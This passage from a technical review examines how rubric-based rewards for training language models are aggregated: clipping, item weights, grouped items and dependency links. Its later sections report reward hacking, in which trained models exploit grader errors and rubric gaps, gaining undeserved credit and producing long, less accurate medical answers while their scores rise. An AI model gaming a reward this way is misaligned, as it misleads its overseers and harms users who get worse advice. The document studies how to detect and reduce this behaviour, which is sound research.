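The paper's own remedy leaves the gains uneven and limits how far any one verdict can move the total. It applies to log-odds, which have no upper limit. For each prompt, the software sorts the log-odds for all items and responses and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to the median of their cluster. It then uses the two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, as limits:

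$$h = \min\{c_+, \max\{c_-, v\}\}$$

Suppose two responses, each judged on four items, get log-odds of −6, −5, −5, −1, 4, 5, 5 and 9. The best split falls between −1 and 4, and the medians of the scores on either side are −5 and 5. Clipping at these medians changes −6 to −5 and 9 to 5, and leaves the other scores alone. This method needs no labels, and in GRPO the software can recalculate the limits for every group of responses.

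Clipping produced more fully correct rankings than raw log-odds with both graders on both datasets, by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from clipping high scores. Across both graders and datasets, clipping only high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends.

The effect on training was larger. The team trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 items each, repeating each method three times. A separate model graded the results on WritingBench out of 100. The average score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw log-odds, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping. All three methods used the same items, weights and grader in training, so the differences between them came from how the software converted that grader's confidence into a score.

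### Official, equal and learned weights

The paper also compared three sets of weights. For this comparison, it changed the definition of a correct ranking to one that matched the order of the totals under PointRubric's official weights, which are 3 for "hard" items and 1 for "soft" ones. With perfect verdicts, the official weights would therefore always produce the correct ranking, but equal weights sometimes would not.

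With real verdicts, the official weights lowered accuracy in four of ten combinations of grader and aggregation method, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. The table shows the percentage of fully correct rankings for Qwen3.6-27B with four of the five methods.

| Aggregation | Equal weights | Official weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-odds | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
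| Yes/no | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Probability | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| Clipped log-odds | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

The percentages imply a test set of about 520 prompts, so each of the official weights' losses amounts to two to five prompts, which doesn't show clear harm. Still, it is surprising that these weights gave no consistent advantage in finding the right answer, since they define it. The grader's mistakes and uneven gains evidently mattered more than the difference between weights of 3 and 1.

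The learned weights raised accuracy in nine of the ten combinations and lowered it in the other by 0.19 points, or one prompt. They came from a network with 609 parameters, trained with the hinge loss that Mu and colleagues used for OpenAI's rule-based rewards. The network takes as input the type of each item and the grader's scores for all the responses, so it can give less weight to an item whose verdicts look unreliable. Its weights therefore help reproduce the official order, but they no longer measure how important each item is.

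### An older result about equal weights

Psychologists studied the same question long before language models. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared "proper" linear models, whose weights best predict an outcome such as a student's grades, with "improper" ones, whose weights are set some other way. Dawes found that even improper models predicted numerical outcomes better than expert intuition, and called equal weighting "quite robust".

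Equal weights can do well because nobody has to estimate them. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) explains this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually wrong, but they don't change from one sample to the next. Suppose the best weights for two items are 0.6 and 0.4. Equal weights of 0.5 are always off by 0.1. If weights fitted to a small sample have a standard error of 0.2, their average squared error is four times that of equal weights. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.1, and the two methods would have about the same error.

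*Robustness of equal weights* (2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes, according to which the result holds only if each predictor has some validity and all of them are on comparable scales. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) adds that equal weights can outperform estimated weights when data are limited and the estimation error exceeds the true differences in importance. In the 1970s, Wainer argued that equal weights help in almost any circumstance, and Pruzek and Frederick replied that they help only in very limited ones.

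Rubrics can easily break these conditions. An item that most bad responses meet has no validity, and when gains differ between items, their verdicts are on different scales. Using standard scores, as Kahneman suggests, is safer than equalising the gains, because it divides by an item's whole spread, including noise, so a tiny gain can't inflate an error without limit. The result also assumes a measurable outcome. We can use grades to check whether an admissions formula worked, but no measurement settles whether a medical answer should favour completeness or brevity.

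### When the choice of weights matters

Weights matter least when responses tend to meet or fail the same items together. Suppose two items are on the same scale and their verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$. One developer weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and another weights them equally. The correlation between the two developers' total scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1.36 + 0.64\rho}}$$

If the items have a correlation of 0.9, the two totals have a correlation of 0.99 and almost always agree. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.86 when the items are unrelated and to 0.69 when they conflict ($\rho = -0.5$). This happens because items that both responses meet, or both fail, cancel out of the comparison, while conflicting items, such as completeness and brevity, often favor different responses, so the weights decide which one wins.

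A weight can also be important but have little effect on average accuracy if the failure it penalizes is rare. If only one response in 50 recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the weight on the item that penalizes this makes no difference to most comparisons. In the few that include such a response, it may decide whether training rewards the dangerous advice. Weights could therefore seem hardly to matter on a benchmark that averages over all pairs, even if they matter in the cases the item was written to catch.

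### Weights fitted to outcomes, and weights a model writes

In coding, developers can check weights against an outcome. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to predict from a coding agent's early steps whether its finished work would pass the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the items and weights for each task by comparing successful and failed attempts. The team found the items useful, but the weights often put too much emphasis on secondary behaviour and too little on the main reason for failure.

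They therefore searched for weights between 0 and 5 that best reproduced the order of the test results, with at most six items active at once. To avoid weights that depended on the grader's noise, they averaged the results over 200 altered copies of the verdicts. In each copy, every score on the five-level scale had a 10% chance each of moving down or up one level. The new weights raised agreement with the test results from 66.41% to 72.88% on 3,410 pairs of attempts that the search hadn't used.

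The improvement may be smaller on new attempts, because the same attempts appeared in both sets of pairs, only paired differently. During later training, the rubric agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of pairs, though by then the model's behaviour had moved away from the attempts the rubric was based on. Yao and colleagues don't report how well equal weights would have done, so some of the gain may have come just from dropping GPT-5.6 Sol's weights.

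Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, compared fixed weights with weights set by a language model. They trained models that use tools, such as web search and file management, and scored each attempt on four dimensions: safe tool choice, safe tool inputs, a safe final response, and helpfulness. In one version, a model set the four weights for each task while writing the items. In the other, people chose one set of weights for each broad type of request.

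All three models tested scored higher on safety with the fixed weights than with weights tailored to each task, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. On ordinary tool use, the difference ranged from −1.0 to +0.8 points. Tailoring the weights brought no clear benefit. In OpenAI's 2024 study, overall results also differed little between hand-set and fitted weights.

Removing a dimension had much larger effects. Removing the score for a safe final response lowered Qwen3-8B's safety by 12.0 points. Removing the score for safe tool inputs raised its safety by 6.2 points but lowered its performance on ordinary tool use by 3.8. Whether the reward includes a dimension seems to matter more than modest changes to the weights.

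### Weights that move during training

A fixed weight also has less effect as training succeeds, because an item that every response in a group meets no longer affects the comparison between them. Several methods from 2026 shift weight towards items that the model still fails.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, recalculate the weights for each group of eight responses. The software averages an item's scores over the group, counting higher-reward responses more, and divides by the maximum score. This gives the item's saturation, $P_k$, between 0 and 1. The new weight is

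$$w'_k \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The software then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. Suppose a developer gives 0.75 to avoiding dangerous advice, with a saturation of 0.9, and 0.25 to including a vivid example, with a saturation of 0.4. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the new weights are 0.08 and 0.92. The developer ranked safety three times as high, but the vivid example now counts twelve times as much. Safety regains weight if the model starts to fail it, though only after the failures have begun.

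The method improved average benchmark results by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed scheme for each of three Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on initially hard items rose from 39.2% with fixed weights to 47.4%, while the rate on easy items barely changed. The improvement appears to come from letting the weights keep changing. The model averaged 48.6 on four benchmarks when they did, but 46.0 when the team froze the new weights at the start, about the same as with fixed equal weights (46.1).

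Huang and colleagues started one run with equal weights and another with weights from GPT-4o. After the adjustment, the two runs' average weights for items with similar room for improvement had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions. The team presents this as robustness to the choice of starting weights, but it also means that the method mostly overrides the judgment of a developer who chose those weights carefully.

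POW3R (Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) also adapts item weights during training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that it raised the average score from 77.8 with ordinary GRPO to 78.7. The paper's own method, which predicts from an item's text how difficult it is and how well it separates responses, added another 0.8 points. The untrained models averaged 70.9, so most of the improvement came from rubric training itself. In one medical training experiment, reweighting did not prevent a collapse.

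Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give stated priorities more protection. Their medical rubrics have four classes of item, with starting weights of 4 for nice-to-have, 5 for should-have, 6 for must-have and 8 for contraindications. At the end of each training stage, a separate round of grading measures how often the model fails each group of items, $L_g$. The software compares this with the average failure rate, $\bar L$, and updates

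$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + 0.1\,(L_g - \bar L), \qquad w_k = \omega_k\, e^{\tau_g}$$

where $\omega_k$ is the item's starting weight. If the model fails a group of must-have items 50% of the time and the average is 30%, their weight rises from 6 to 6.12. No weight can rise by more than 20% or fall by more than about 17%.

A further rule keeps the four classes in order, but only among items with the same label for how they respond to a changed fact, such as the patient's age. When the labels differ, a nice-to-have item's weight can rise to 4.8 while a should-have item's falls to 4.2, but a nice-to-have item can't overtake a must-have item, whose minimum is 5. The final weights therefore roughly preserve the original priorities, though the starting weights were fairly close together.

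MetaRubric adjusts the weights and beat GRPO with a fixed rubric in all 21 comparisons. It also rewrites items, checks that responses contain the evidence for each verdict and adds a question-answering reward, so the gain may not come from the weights alone. When Fan and Yoon removed parts of the method, adjusting the weights mattered more than rewriting the items on a dental imaging benchmark, but less on HealthBench Hard. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be noise.

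They also retrained Qwen3-4B from the beginning with the final rubric held fixed. It scored 9.0 for accuracy on HealthBench Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for GRPO with the original rubric. The final weights and wording had adapted to mistakes the model made late in training, which probably made them less useful to a model starting again.

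## What a weighted sum lets a model trade away

*Focal Reward* and *MetaRubric* change the weights during training, but both still add up the weighted verdicts, so a response can make up for a failed item by meeting others, which is called compensation. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 items with a total weight of 233. A response that doesn't list urgent warning signs loses 10 points, but it can earn 15 by repeating that the pain followed an accident (8) and mentioning that whiplash is a common injury (7).

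Training also favours whichever items are easiest to meet. If a model meets item $i$ with probability $p_i$ and all the weights are positive, its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An extra 10 percentage points of probability therefore add the same amount to the score on any two items of equal weight. Deciding correctly whether someone needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while reminding them to drink water takes almost none. The score gives no extra reward for improving the harder item first. This argument describes what the reward favours and doesn't prove that training will find the easy route.

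### Higher scores, worse answers

The paper tested this by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts. Doubao-mini graded the items during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the trained models on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific items, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus items, which check, for example, whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

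After 300 steps with a weighted sum, the 4B model's coverage had risen from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's answers became almost four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items, one of which requires that an emergency referral not be too wordy or indirect. In a repeat of the 4B runs, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 steps.

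The size of the fall depends on the grader. It was about 8 points (78.0 to 69.8) with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader, and about 19 points (33.7 to 14.4) with GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians on these items nearly as well as physicians agree with one another, though less well on items about complex responses. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had reported this reversal earlier in 2026.

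### Groups that count only as a whole

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every item in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with item $i$ and 0 otherwise, where complying with a negative item means avoiding the fault. For a group of items $I_k$,

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

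If the model meets each item independently with probability $p_i$, then a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Improving on an item therefore increases the expected reward more when the model usually meets the rest of the item's group. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted items in two pairs. In one pair, the model gets a triage decision (how urgently the user needs care) right with probability 0.2 and includes a tip with probability 0.9. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward rises by 0.25 per unit increase in the probability of meeting any item. Under grouping, it rises by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per unit for the triage decision and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per unit for the tip.

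The benefit depends on how the items are paired. If the triage decision shared a group with another item that the model meets 20% of the time, meeting either one would add only 0.10 to the expected reward, less than under the sum. If the other group held two tips with probabilities of 0.9, meeting either tip would add 0.45, so the incentive to perfect the tips would be stronger than before. ProRubric can produce such pairings because it groups items by stages of a consultation, without regard to difficulty.

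A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the grader gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the group fail whatever else the response contains. The rubric for the car accident becomes four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent. More good advice could offset an ordinary deduction, but it can't restore the credit for a group whose failure clause applies.

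Groups can still compensate for one another. A response that fails the emergency group but satisfies the other three scores 174/233 = 0.75. The possible causes also count twice as much as recognising an emergency, because each group's weight is the sum of its items' weights.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about images. If the grader confirms that a response has fallen into a listed pitfall, the response loses its credit for both the final answer and the positive rubric items.

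### An edit test before training

The ProRubric team also looked for bad incentives without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. The table compares four ways of scoring. The middle two keep the items' original wording.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Joint groups | One overall score | ProRubric |
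|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name something on the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

If the two effects add, an answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item from the checklist would gain about 6.4 points under the weighted sum, while the effects would cancel out under ProRubric.

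The paper attributes the large penalty for the needless test to failure clauses. But the test also lowered the reward by 4.5 points when the grader gave one overall score using the original items, which have no such clauses. Deleting the key advice lowered all four rewards only slightly, so none of them strongly protected the most important part of an answer.

### What reduced the damage

The team then retrained the 4B model with one change at a time. Except for the untrained model, each row is an average of three training runs.

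| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original items in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
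| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

The failure of the new weights matters most to anyone hoping to correct a reward by editing its weights. The team tripled the weights of critical items, set those of formatting and duplicate items to zero, and penalised needless tests. If all the items had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5% of the total to about 38%, and the model could still have earned plenty of easy points from the rest. The team tried only one reweighting, and a more extreme one might work better. If one item weighed more than all the others combined, passing the others could not outweigh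 failing it, but the model would still earn points for padding.

Putting the original items into joint groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using one overall score recovered slightly more. The grader received the whole rubric in one call with both the weighted sum and joint groups, so the gain from grouping didn't come from showing it more items at once. Results for the 8B model were similar, at 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that one overall score beat the explicit sum.

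These results don't show that strict conjunction caused the improvement. ProRubric did about as well when each group could earn partial credit on a four-level scale. A single overall score, which involves no conjunction, did equally well. In all of the better rewards, no item earns points separately. The failure clauses also made little measurable difference. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, less than the spread between ProRubric's three runs, though the team's method removed only the most explicit ones.

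Another experiment suggests that missing items were also part of the problem. The team added one item to every rubric, on whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. With the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as large a gain as from joint grouping. It also rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with one overall score. The new item covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' test items, so the gain is less surprising. Even so, a developer who keeps a weighted sum can recover part of the loss by adding an item for what the rubric left out.

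The main runs didn't penalize the model for drifting from the starting model. Adding that penalty helped only in combination with grouping. At a penalty strength of 0.01, the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5. At 0.04, the weighted sum's appropriateness rose to 49.3, but its coverage was 28.4, barely above the untrained model's.

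Imitation produced more appropriate answers than any of these rewards. The team fine-tuned the 4B model on responses released with the training data, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. The rubric scores were evidently good enough to choose among six existing responses, but they became harmful when the model could keep adjusting its answers to raise them. Imitation also lowered other results, including a drop of 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark.

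### Other subjects and the remaining gap

The damage varied by domain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 prompts in each of four domains. It used the same general items in every domain: whether the answer puts the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Domain | Untrained 4B model | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
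|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Many of the medical items can be met just by mentioning something, and in the edit test such mentions added more points in medicine than in any other domain. Science items may require more, such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming things added no points there. But correct, unrequested material raised the weighted sum in all four domains, by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. The increase in science could explain why answers there became less focused.

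The writing results don't fit this explanation. Unrequested material earned 18.9 points, more than in science or dialogue, yet the answers improved, and the paper doesn't establish why. Its claim that aggregation causes the damage is also weaker for science, where changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 lost points. ProRubric, which also rewrites the items, recovered 7.5.

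ProRubric's medical model remained 17.3 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers were still more than three times as long. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can raise the total. Judges given no rubric gave conflicting results on whether the training had helped. In pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer 67% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer 80% of the time.

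### Credit that depends on other items

Grouping treats every item in a group alike, but some items make sense only if a response meets another item first. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records these dependencies in a graph. Its method, GEAR, uses a language model before training to read the prompt and rubric and link each dependent item to its prerequisites. The instructions to that model include these examples.

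| Kind of link | Prerequisite | Dependent item | Share kept if the prerequisite fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
| Strong | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is probably not the main cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) | 0 |

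The grader gives each item a probability $p_i$. Starting with items that have no prerequisites, GEAR calculates an adjusted probability

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{prerequisites of } i} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share in the last column. It then uses these adjusted probabilities in the ordinary weighted sum. Suppose the grader gives 0.9 to the conclusion about potassium. If the explanation has a probability of only 0.1, the conclusion counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If the explanation has 0.95, the conclusion counts as 0.86.

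In the pregnancy example, the prerequisite is about what the response mentions, so a response that recommended the unsafe drug without mentioning the pregnancy would not be penalized. The link should instead depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which the grader can learn from the prompt.

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a plain sum and with hard gating, which uses the same links as GEAR but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

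| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The Qwen model scored 65.6 with randomly rearranged links, so removing credit arbitrarily doesn't help. A simpler alternative, writing each condition into the dependent item and keeping the plain sum, achieved about half of GEAR's gain. It raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

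Lv and colleagues also had people check 180 of the links, and 91.7% were valid. The check didn't measure how many links were missing. GEAR limits compensation only between linked items, so a response that makes a wrong triage decision still gets full credit for a reminder to drink water unless the graph connects the two.

The benchmark scores also measure coverage more than appropriateness, because they reflect how well responses meet the same kind of rubric that the models trained on. In the ProRubric study, such a score rose while the answers got worse. A blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses provides better evidence. People preferred GEAR to the plain sum in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the responses fitted the rubrics and didn't check the medical or legal facts as experts would.

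### The costs of strict grouping

Strict rules produce more ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward. When ProRubric's items were all grouped together, this happened in 63% to 66% of GRPO's groups of responses, which may explain that version's lower coverage. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that a reward of 0 or 1 for the final outcome gave a much lower average during training than item-by-item scoring. A low average can mean that many groups contain only zeros, though it does no harm in itself.

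One wrong verdict can also remove a response's credit for a whole group of items. The trained grader that Yu and colleagues used judged 95.0% of items correctly but got every item right on only 87.3% of responses, even though their rubrics averaged about three items. Lv and colleagues think uncertain verdicts explain why hard gating did worse than the plain sum.

A strict reward can still work well when the task is all-or-nothing. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow several instructions at once, and its benchmark counts a response only if it meets every item. The model averaged 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 with a reward equal to the share of items met. But the share-based reward scored higher on instructions from earlier in a conversation (64.4 to 56.4). An equal mix of the two has a reported average of 55.7, but its three component scores average 52.8, lower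 than with either reward alone, so the results don't show a steady gain from stricter scoring.

Grouping may also be a poor fit for questions that call for breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of the scholarly literature, ProRubric scored lower than the weighted sum: 61.1 against 62.9 with the 4B model, and 64.9 against 65.8 with the 8B model. The 4B gap is within the variation between runs, but ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main methods and leave out specialised ones that the weighted-sum model listed.

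## How trained models exploit item-based rewards

Compensation can distort training even when every verdict is right and no item is missing. In practice, graders also make mistakes and rubrics have gaps, and training rewards a model when its response happens to benefit from either. Suppose a rubric item requires a response to say when to see a doctor about a burn. If the response says only "get help if needed" and the grader marks the item as met, the grader is wrong. If another response meets every item but also recommends putting butter on the burn, a better grader wouldn't help, because the rubric has no item that penalizes that advice.

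### Checking the grader against a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap 2024 model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts in each subject. The panel used the same items and weights as the training grader, so any gap between their scores comes from different verdicts on individual items.

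The team then looked at newly credited items, meaning those that the training grader marks as met now but marked as unmet 25 steps earlier:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}$$

In the table, the agreement figures come from responses that the model wrote before training.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | Exploitation rate during training |
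|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers from the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

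The rate can rise even when the model isn't finding more mistakes to exploit. Suppose the grader wrongly credits 39 new items in every period, while genuine improvements fall from 61 to 21 as the model runs out of easy gains. The rate then rises from 39% to 65%, although the number of new mistakes stays the same. The scores are better evidence that undeserved credit was accumulating, because GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

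The panel is also made up of models, so the team compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet items, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. This supports calling GPT-4o-mini the weaker grader, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit it gave when the panel disagreed may have been correct. The responses in this check came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from models trained to score well with a grader.

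### What graders get wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, concludes that rubric graders err mostly by crediting items they should reject. From their four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited an item that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

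| Kind of mistake | Item | What the response says | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of an item | Says to cool the burn and cover it | Only to cool it | 36.0% |
| Treating something implied as stated | Explains why ice is harmful | Only to avoid ice | 34.6% |
| Accepting a loose match | Says to cool the burn for 20 minutes | Something general about cooling | 29.4% |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same. In the most common type, 32.9% of all cases, the grader gave full credit when only one of two requirements was met, even though it was instructed to check that every part was met. Splitting such items, as *Chasing the Tail* recommends, should prevent many of these mistakes.

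Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether graders' credit depends on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit for an item, deleting whatever the item required and leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two graders gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. No person appears to have checked the edits, and any incomplete deletions would make the graders look worse than they are.

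In their remedy, the grader gives three scores per item: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The item's final score is the lowest of the three, so a response with 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.1 for content gets 0.1. But the same grader gives all three scores, so if it credits missing content in one score, it may repeat the error in the others.

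### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Exploiting GPT-4o-mini eventually made the medical answers worse on an outside test. Mahmoud and colleagues tested checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 at step 350 and still scored 31.6 at the end.

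GPT-4o-mini's own score gave no reason to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of training. Three frontier models could have found the peak, but running them on every item at every checkpoint is expensive. The team therefore looked for a signal that needs no grader at all, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, let it write ten responses to each test question, and measured how probable those responses were with and without the rubric in view:

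$$\Delta = \text{average of } \bigl[\log P(\text{response} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{response} \mid \text{question and rubric})\bigr]$$

The log probabilities are averaged per token. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards 0 as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for unprompted.

In all four runs the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it was closest to 0 within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the GPT-4o-mini runs the gap stalled or reversed midway through training. Stopping there brought a modest gain. Across the three model sizes, the checkpoint that GPT-4o-mini scored highest was between 0.45 and 1.81 points out of 100 below the best panel score, while the checkpoint chosen by the gap was at most 0.13 points below it.

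In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, no checkpoint from the GPT-4o-mini run scored above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, and training taught it to do so without seeing the rubric only some of the time.

The gap can't reveal items missing from the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to that rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end of training, while the answers got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

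### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical model from the GPT-OSS-120B run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. The table shows the panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

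| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require accuracy or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" items that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and prohibition items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rise was largest for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could be misleading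 or bloated.

However, the judges without a rubric had instructions that favoured short answers. They had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They also rated correctness by the number of errors, which penalises length. When a model met more "contains" items on a given prompt, it made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. Much of the fall in correctness may therefore come from making more claims, and a reader who wanted a thorough answer might object less to the extra errors than these judges did.

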